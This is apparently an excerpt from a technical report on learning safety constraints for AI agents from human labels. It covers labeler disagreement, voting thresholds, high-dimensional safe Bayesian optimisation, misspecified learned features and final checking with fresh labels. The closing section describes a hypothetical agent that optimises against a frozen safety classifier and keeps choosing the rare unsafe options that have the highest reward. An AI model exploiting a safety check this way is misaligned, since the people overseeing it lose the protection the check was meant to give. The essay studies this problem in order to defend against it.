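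Demographic categories also leave most of the disagreement unexplained. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found that these categories only weakly predicted the ratings in DICES. But Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences between groups in the same data (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*). They recorded which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appeared in each text and fitted a simple rule to each annotator's labels. Both findings can be true, since two groups may give similar ratings on average while objecting to different things.

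These labels are all for text and images. Agent logs are longer, and the harm may lie in a single command whose effect only a specialist would recognise, so shared error could well be more common in labels for logs. The simulated labelers used to judge driving controllers and to provide labels for SABRE had none of these problems.

### Whose threshold is it?

Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement, and each affects the guarantees differently. Some labelers misunderstand the task or make careless mistakes, which is ordinary noise that better instructions and more votes can reduce. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, for instance about quoting offensive language for educational purposes. The constraint then isn't fully defined, and the company has to clarify the policy before there is a correct answer to learn. Sometimes people understand the policy but hold different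 values. There are then several constraint functions, one for each standard, and the learner combines them into one without a specified rule for doing so. The causes can overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

Suppose some labelers would allow refunds up to 0.30 without approval, and others would allow up to 0.50. The learner should settle on 0.30 if 51% of the pool are strict, and on 0.50 if only 49% are. Every limit between the two gets 49% approval in the first case and 51% in the second. The gap from 50% is only 0.01, so the learner needs about 23,000 answers at a single limit to find out which case applies. Those answers would reveal only whether the company happened to recruit more strict labelers or more lenient ones. With an exact tie, the disputed range is a flat region where choosing queries cleverly gains nothing.

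The theorems treat $g$ and $h$ as given. A 1% failure probability means the learner has probably found the boundary for this pool of labelers and this voting rule, even if a slightly different pool would have put it elsewhere.

Requiring more than a simple majority can make the result less sensitive to recruitment. If the threshold is 90% approval, the strict group can block the disputed limits as long as it makes up more than 10% of the pool. But a threshold that high leaves little room for ordinary slips. If labelers err on 12% of even the easy cases, roughly the rate of mismatches on BabelSafe's plain requests, a clearly acceptable option gets only 88% approval, and the learner would reject everything. A threshold of 80% would allow for such slips, and a strict group of about 11% could still block the disputed limits.

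The company could instead require approval from a majority of every group, which protects groups too small to affect the overall vote. Each group then has its own constraint, and an option is safe only if it meets all of them. With the 30 groups of Rastogi and colleagues, 60% approval in each and a total failure probability of 1%, certifying a single option takes about 400 answers per group, or 12,000 in all, compared with 230 for one pool. The certified safe set would also shrink to the options that every group accepts. The company would still have to choose which groups to count, since people within each group disagree too.

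*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) suggests finding out how the groups differ by measuring how strongly each group's ratings respond to the severity of the harm. If two groups rank behaviours in the same order but set different safety thresholds, they share a constraint function and differ only in the threshold $h$. The company can then learn one function from everybody's answers and debate the threshold separately. If the groups rank the behaviours differently, for example because one worries most about privacy and the other about lost money, no single threshold can represent both.

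## Do the guarantees survive high-dimensional inputs and learned features?

A refund limit takes one number to describe, and a rover's position takes two. But to describe everything an AI agent does, a company would more likely feed the transcript to a neural network and use the network's internal activations as features. A small language model produces 768 features, and larger ones produce several thousand.

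High-dimensional inputs and learned features raise separate problems. High dimension would be a problem even if the learner had a perfect model of the constraint. Learned features represent the constraint only approximately, which would be a problem even with only ten features.

### Counting cells

Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100 cells in two dimensions, and a boundary that crosses the grid once passes through about 10 of them. In ten dimensions, the grid has 10 billion cells, and the boundary passes through about a billion. If the boundary can bend independently in each of those billion cells, the learner has to query them all. At 5.3 seconds per label, that would take one person about 170 years without a break.

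Choosing a kernel rules out most such boundaries, but the common kernels still allow a great many. For the squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, the information gain from $T$ queries grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$, and LSE's guarantee requires $T/(\log T)^{d+2} \ge C/\varepsilon^2$. With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 6 million queries in two dimensions and $4\times10^{22}$ in ten.

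The rougher Matérn kernels are worse because their information gain grows roughly like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness. SafeOpt's theorem requires $t/(\beta_t^2\gamma_t)$ to reach a certain value, but $\beta_t^2$, the square of the proven multiplier, itself grows like $\gamma_t$. The ratio therefore keeps growing only if $d < 2\nu$. For the popular $\nu = 5/2$, the theorem gives no finishing time in five or more dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues note that SafeOpt's exploration guarantee depends on the kernel for this reason.

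A linear boundary takes far fewer queries to learn because $d$ weights determine all of it, and every query gives information about those weights. The information gain grows only like $d\log T$, and the best design keeps $x^\top A(p)^{-1}x$ at or below $d$. Suppose the company has 10,000 options with gaps of at least 0.1, the noise has variance 1, and $\delta = 0.05$. The formula for a fixed design gives about 26,000 queries with 10 features and 2 million with 768. The number of queries grows in proportion to $d$, not exponentially.

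### Searching only part of the space

Several methods make safe search feasible in more dimensions by not mapping the full safe set. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduces LineBO, which searches along one line at a time. It draws a line through the best point so far, finds the best point on that line and repeats. The safe version runs SafeOpt on each line. This makes the computation easy because a grid with 100 points per axis has 100 points on a line, compared with $10^{20}$ in ten dimensions.

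Global search along random lines is still hard when the reward varies in many directions. Let $d_e$ be the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the reward varies. After $K$ random lines, the shortfall from the best reward is at most on the order of $(1/K)^{2/(d_e-1)}$, plus the error of the line searches. Ignoring constants, a shortfall of 0.01 takes 100 lines if $d_e = 3$ and a billion if $d_e = 10$. Progress is much faster near an optimum where the reward is shaped like a bowl. The number of queries there grows roughly like $d^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100,000 for ten dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

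Both results are for problems without a safety constraint. When there is a safety constraint, each line search inherits SafeOpt's safety guarantee, but no theorem shows that the lines lead to the optimum. For example, if the safe set is U-shaped and the learner starts in one arm, SafeOpt could follow the curve to the best point in the other arm, but there may be no straight safe line to that point.

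The researchers used LineBO to tune the Swiss free-electron laser, a large X-ray machine, adjusting between 5 and 40 settings. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, it found a higher pulse energy than the operators' previous setting. The safe version kept the pulse energy above its required minimum. Machine time allowed only a few runs, and the researchers couldn't check electron losses, another safety constraint, because the monitors were unavailable. Fiedler and colleagues list this work among those that used a heuristic multiplier, so the proof didn't cover the runs.

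### Staying away from the boundary

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without a GP altogether. Their method, LB-SGD, climbs towards higher values of

$$f(x) + \eta\,\log\big(g(x) - h\big),$$

where $f$ is the reward. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as $g(x)$ approaches the threshold, which pushes the search away from the boundary. A smaller $\eta$ lets it get closer.

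At each step, the learner measures $f$ and $g$ at the current option and at random points on a small sphere around it, and uses the differences to estimate their gradients. It uses a known limit on how fast the gradient of $g$ can change to decide how large the sphere may be and how far it may move. Each move may use up at most half of the remaining margin, so if $g$ is 0.4 above the threshold now, it will be at least 0.2 above after the move.

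With probability at least $1-\delta$, every query is safe, and the method finds an approximate local optimum after on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^7$ queries. Going from 2 to 10 dimensions multiplies the number of queries by only 25, but halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 128. Ignoring constants, with noise of size 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is a billion queries in 10 dimensions and 6 trillion in 768. If the problem is convex, the power of $1/\varepsilon$ falls to 6. Usmanova and colleagues calculate that about three of those six powers arise because the constraints are unknown.

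In simulations, LB-SGD needed fewer queries than SafeOpt and LineBO on a four-dimensional problem with linear constraints and very little noise. A second comparison, with LineBO in up to 20 dimensions, used a problem whose optimum lay on the boundary. Near such an optimum, only a narrow range of directions both stays safe and improves the objective. The random lines that LineBO searches along nearly always miss that range, so it got stuck. LineBO did well once the constraint was moved away from the optimum.

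Their largest test trained a simulated robot's controller with about 588,400 parameters. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, credits LB-SGD with scaling to high-dimensional controllers for which safe Bayesian optimisation is impractical. That is fair for the computation, but the theorem didn't apply to this test. The method took its measurements from a learned model of the robot's world, and the model's errors violate the assumption of unbiased measurements. Training started from a controller that was already safe on an easier version of the task. The controller stayed safe when the task became harder, but it earned slightly less reward than a standard penalty method, which quickly exceeded the limits.

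LB-SGD also produces a single option and the path to it. It doesn't certify a region, so the company can't use it to determine whether some other behaviour is acceptable.

### Safe in any dimension, but slow to spread

LoSBO's safety rule uses only a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a noise limit $E$, so its safety proof doesn't depend on the dimension. The original algorithm needs a grid, which Fiedler and colleagues removed in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB. Each measurement $y$ at an input $x$ certifies a ball around $x$ with radius $(y - E - h)/L$, and the certified set is the union of these balls. The learner searches each ball separately for the point with the highest upper bound on its value, which is fast in ten dimensions.

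A ball covers very little of a high-dimensional space. If each query certifies every point within a distance of 0.3, one ball covers 28% of a unit square, and four might nearly cover it. In ten dimensions, a ball of the same radius covers 0.0015% of the unit cube, so covering the cube would take at least 66,000 balls. LoS-GP-UCB can stay safe in ten dimensions, but with a realistic number of queries it explores only a small part of the safe set. Like LoSBO, it has no guarantee about how much it explores.

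Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with 2, 6 and 10 inputs, making 100 queries from each of 100 random starting points. They compared it only with random search and calculated $L$ from the true function.

### Reaching a separate safe region

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different limitation of SafeOpt, which can't cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one on the other side. The algorithm can try a controller it hasn't certified because it monitors the experiment and intervenes. During earlier safe runs, it records which states the robot passed through and which controllers were safe from there. If a new controller is about to take the robot away from these states, GoSafeOpt switches to a recorded backup.

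With high probability, no experiment violates the constraint, and under further conditions the algorithm finds the best safe controller overall. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm with seven joints. In their abstract, "high-dimensional" refers to systems whose physical state has many dimensions. The algorithm still chooses from a finite list of controller settings, and the earlier cell count applies to those settings.

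The need for a working backup restricts the method to certain constraints. It suits a limit on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, but not a limit on a total, because the run before the switch and the backup after it can each stay within the limit while their sum exceeds it. The system's future must also depend only on its current state, and that state must not change by more than a known amount between two measurements. A software agent that has just sent a payment fails the last condition, since nothing it does next can bring the money back.

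### Shrinking the space first

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents HDSafeBO, an algorithm that compresses each option to a shorter list of numbers and fits GPs to these. It searches only a box around the best safe option found so far. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures.

The most important difference from SafeOpt is what counts as safe enough to try. The user sets a required probability of safety $\alpha$, and HDSafeBO permits any option with

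$$\mu(x) + \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(x) \ge h.$$

When $\alpha$ is 90%, the multiplier is $-1.28$ and the rule uses a lower confidence bound, as SafeOpt does, but when $\alpha$ is below 50%, the multiplier is positive and the rule uses an upper bound. With $\alpha = 30\%$, the learner may try an option with a predicted value 0.1 below the threshold and a standard deviation of 0.2, which has a 69% chance of being unsafe under the model. The upper bound lets the search jump between separate safe regions and keeps it from stalling, but most queries can then be violations without breaking the guarantee.

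Wei and colleagues tested HDSafeBO on random functions of 1,000 inputs that varied along only 40 directions. HDSafeBO compressed the inputs to 50 numbers. Of its 500 samples per run, including 200 initial ones, 81% were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for five other methods. SafeOpt couldn't expand its seed set. HDSafeBO also found better options and had the smallest total violation, but 95 samples per run were still unsafe.

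In a second simulation, the method learned to hold a bottle upright with a model of the human arm. The controller had 3,575 parameters, which the researchers reduced to 325. The other methods made no progress with all 3,575 parameters, and with 325 they were less efficient and tried more unsafe controllers than this method did.

The algorithm then chose spinal stimulation patterns for a paraplegic patient in 504 trials over a month. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three patterns, or 0.6%, were unsafe and caused large leg movements, but no pain or injury. This is much better than the simulation result, but clinicians had already restricted the patterns to a plausible range and supplied 132 starting configurations. Wei and colleagues warn that the method may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

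The safety guarantee also requires that compression preserve the distances between options. A kernel that depends only on distance then gives the same predictions before and after compression. But compressing 1,000 numbers to 50 can't preserve all distances, and the researchers acknowledge that imperfect compression can lead to unsafe choices.

### Demonstrations that touch the limit

An expert's demonstration can contain more information than a yes/no label. If the company asks an employee to give a customer the largest refund the rules allow, that one refund shows the cut-off directly, while bisection needs seven yes/no answers to locate it within 0.01.

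*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies the same idea to robots. The learner picks a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them probably runs along an obstacle the learner is unsure about. Where the expert's path bends around an obstacle, the learner infers a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces there. It adds both to a Gaussian process and picks the next start and goal.

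In a simulation of a quadcopter with a 12-dimensional state, the method classified 99.19% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.23% when starts and goals were chosen at random. However, the obstacle was an ordinary three-dimensional shape, so the constraint itself was not high-dimensional. Only the robot arm experiment had a high-dimensional constraint, which involved all seven joints. The researchers give no accuracy for it because sampling a seven-dimensional space thoroughly is too hard.

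The paper proves no bound on the number of demonstrations. Its inferences also rely on the expert taking a locally optimal path and never breaking the rule. An employee who gives smaller refunds than necessary out of caution would teach the learner too strict a limit.

### When the features are only approximately right

Now suppose the company has a neural network whose features make the constraint almost linear. For some weights $\theta$, every option satisfies $g(x) = \theta^\top x + e(x)$, where $|e(x)|$ is at most the misspecification error $\zeta$. How much harm does a small $\zeta$ do?

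Let the learner collect so many answers that the noise averages out completely. With shares $p_i$ of the queries going to options $x_i$, least squares predicts $\theta^\top x$ with an error of

$$\Big|\sum_i p_i\,x^\top A(p)^{-1}x_i\;e(x_i)\Big| \;\le\; \zeta\sum_i p_i\,\big|x^\top A(p)^{-1}x_i\big| \;\le\; \zeta\sqrt{x^\top A(p)^{-1}x}.$$

The last step holds because an average of absolute values is at most the square root of the average square, which here equals $x^\top A(p)^{-1}x$. The best design keeps this quantity at or below $d$, so the error is at most $\zeta\sqrt d$. Adding the option's own $e(x)$ gives a bound of $\zeta(1+\sqrt d)$. The small errors at the queried options can all shift the prediction in the same direction, and their combined effect can grow with the number of features.

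MELK's theorem contains the same square root with larger constants. Mason and colleagues define a band around the threshold within which MELK may misclassify options however many queries it makes. Without regularisation, which would add a further error, the band extends on each side by at most

$$4\zeta\,(2+\sqrt d).$$

It can be narrower than this, because only the options near the threshold determine its width.

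| Features | Least-squares error, $\zeta = 0.01$ | MELK's band, $\zeta = 0.01$ | $\zeta$ at which MELK's band is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.0048 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.0021 |
| 768 | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.0008 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 0.0004 |

If the company scales the constraint from $-1$ to 1 with the threshold at 0, no option has a gap larger than 1. With 768 features and an error of 0.01, the worst-case band therefore covers every possible value, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a single correct classification. With 10 features, the theorem still guarantees that the options MELK declares safe are unsafe by at most 0.21. The company can exclude the unsafe ones with a stricter threshold, as it could with the tolerance $\varepsilon$, but it would lose some safe options with values up to 0.42.

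Using fewer directions can narrow the band. Learned features often vary mostly along a few directions, and Mason and colleagues show that with regularisation the band depends on the information gain, which can be small even when there are many features. But regularisation suppresses the weak directions, so the model's error rises if one of them separates harmless payments from fraudulent ones.

$\zeta$ is also hard to know because it is the largest error over all options. A network with an average error of at most 0.001 can still have a $\zeta$ of 1 because of one strange transcript. As with the RKHS norm, data can prove that a guess is too low but not that it is high enough.

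### Why more labels don't help

The square root comes from the problem rather than from MELK. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang (2020) gave a construction in which features with a small error are almost useless. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) showed that a bandit learner may have to check essentially every option to find one within about $\zeta$ of the best, but that checking only a few is enough to get within about $\zeta\sqrt d$.

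An example for safe sets works the same way. In 1,024 dimensions, there are 525,312 unit vectors such that any two are either orthogonal or have an inner product with absolute value $1/32$. Each vector is the feature vector of one option. If $g = -0.32$ for one option and $g = 0$ for all the others, and the threshold is $-0.16$, then that one option is unsafe by 0.16 and the others are safe by 0.16.

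A linear model fits this constraint almost perfectly. If the weights are $-0.32$ times the exception's feature vector, the prediction for the exception is exactly right, and every other prediction is off by at most $0.32/32 = 0.01$. Yet querying any ordinary option returns 0 whichever option is the exception, so the learner can only check the options one by one. Even with perfect answers, it needs about 263,000 queries on average to find the unsafe option, whose gap is 16 times the model's error.

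Some conditions rule out such examples:

- **Large gaps.** If every gap is well above $\zeta\sqrt d$, the features are good enough, and a learner such as MELK can classify everything.
- **Few options.** A company with 200 candidate configurations can label each one directly and ignore the features.
- **Few relevant features.** Dong and Yang showed in 2023 that if only $s$ of the weights differ from zero, a learner can get within about $\zeta$ of the best option with on the order of $(d/\zeta)^s$ queries. With 768 features, $\zeta = 0.01$ and $s = 2$, that is still 6 billion.
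- **Errors that vanish where they matter.** Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) assume that the model's error at an option is proportional to how far the option is from the best one, and recover the usual regret rate. The counterpart for safe sets would be a network that is most accurate at the boundary. Human labels are least consistent there, so this is probably the wrong way round for networks trained on them.

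### Features that change and features that collide

The linear theory assumes the feature vectors are fixed before any labels are collected, but a company would retrain its network as labels come in. Retraining invalidates the old confidence intervals. The old labels remain valid because they are attached to behaviours rather than to feature vectors. With 768 features and 500 labels, a linear model can usually fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones. If the same labels were also used to learn the features, a good fit is weak evidence that the model will predict new options correctly.

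The simplest solution is to freeze the network and collect new labels for the linear model. But MELK estimates the weights from each round's answers alone, so the company could in principle retrain the network between rounds, as long as $\zeta$ is a valid limit for every version of the network.

When two behaviours get the same feature vector, retraining can't always separate them. Suppose the agent refunds a customer's own card in one transcript and a stranger's card in another, and the network reads only a summary that omits the card number. Any function of the features then gives both the same value, so if $g$ is 0.5 for the first and $-0.5$ for the second, the function is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. In general, $\zeta$ is at least half the difference in $g$ between two options that share a vector.

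Near-collisions are also a problem for GPs. If two inputs have similarity 0.999, a function that changes from $+1$ to $-1$ between them has an RKHS norm of at least 45. The safety proofs then need to multiply the posterior standard deviation by more than 45, and the learner would rarely certify anything. A company that assumes a norm of 5 gets much narrower confidence intervals, but the learner may certify the second input as safe after seeing only the first.

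Neural networks can also supply their own uncertainty estimates. A common method trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Their disagreement is often a useful guide to which option to label next, but it isn't a confidence interval with proven coverage. All the networks learn from the same labels, so they may agree on a mistake, and none can detect information missing from their shared input.

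*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) proves confidence intervals for neural networks in bandit problems. However, the proof requires a network so wide that training barely changes its features. Such a network behaves almost like a fixed kernel, so the intervals again depend on the information gain and a norm bound, and the problem of dimension returns.

### What theory says about neural active learning

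Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, gave the first nearly optimal bounds on the number of labels needed for deep active learning. They assume that the share of labelers who approve an option varies smoothly with the input, and they use a network large enough to approximate that share, so it doesn't have to represent the constraint exactly. The algorithm queries labels only where networks that fit the data so far still give different predictions.

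The number of labels matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how large the region of disagreement can be. But for smooth functions, that rate is exponential in the dimension. If the approval share has one derivative and crosses 50% steadily, the earlier figure of $10^{11}$ labels in ten dimensions grows to $10^{769}$ in 768 dimensions. For a smaller class of functions, which shallow networks represent efficiently, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ stays bounded as the dimension grows.

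A second result lets the classifier abstain on options where labelers are nearly evenly split. The number of labels then grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, even without an assumption about the noise. The dimension still matters, because the network must approximate the approval share closely enough to determine when to abstain, and for general smooth functions the number of weights this requires grows exponentially with $d$. Abstaining suits safety well because the company can send the undecided cases to a person.

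Both results bound an average error over the distribution of inputs. They don't certify individual options or limit violations during learning, and they assume that training finds the best-fitting network. They are useful for sandbox tests but can't replace SafeOpt's guarantee in live tests.

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn several linear constraints on a language model's internal representations. Together, the constraints enclose a safe polytope, a region with flat sides. In the notation used here, $g(x)$ is the smallest margin over all the sides, and $h = 0$. If a representation falls outside the polytope, the method moves it back inside before the model continues writing. The method reduced the success of adversarial attacks on several models while largely preserving their performance on ordinary tasks. Different sides of the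 polytope also came to detect different kinds of harm.

The polytope has the same shape as the safe regions in DOSLB's theory, but it has none of that theory's guarantees. The method learns from an existing set of labelled examples and doesn't choose its queries. No theorem bounds how many labels it needs or how often it accepts something harmful.

If the safe region were a polytope, any mixture of safe representations would also be safe, so the company could take the cautious option of certifying only the region between its known safe examples. In high dimensions, that region contains very little. If examples scatter symmetrically around a centre in 768 dimensions, the company would need 1,536 of them for even the centre to have a 50% chance of lying inside the region. Covering a typical new example, which is far from the centre, would take vastly more.

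### Checking a learned boundary with fresh labels

A company can remove the dependence on both the dimension and $\zeta$ by settling for a weaker guarantee. It trains any classifier, freezes it, and has people label a random sample of the options the classifier accepts. If 299 labels in a row come back safe, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the accepted options are unsafe. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 safe labels in a row. These numbers are the same for 10 features and for 4,096, and they don't depend on how the classifier works.

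If the company wants to try 20 cut-offs on the classifier's score and keep the best, it has to divide the failure probability among them, so each cut-off needs 597 safe labels instead of 299. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for many kinds of error. The high-confidence version of Safe RLHF also ends with a test on held-out data, but a cost model, not a person, scores the replies.

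The company can't reuse the classifier's training labels for this test. An active learner picks points near the boundary to label, so they aren't a random sample of what the classifier accepts, and the classifier has already been fitted to them. Active learning can still reduce the number of labels needed for training, but the final check needs a separate set.

The guarantee is about a share of options, so it doesn't certify any particular one, and it holds only for the distribution the company sampled from. This matters a great deal when an agent optimises against the classifier. Suppose 0.5% of the accepted options are unsafe, and these have the highest reward. A random sample would rarely contain one, but an agent that always picks the accepted option with the highest reward would pick an unsafe one every time. So the company has to sample from what the trained agent does, and repeat the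 test whenever the agent changes.
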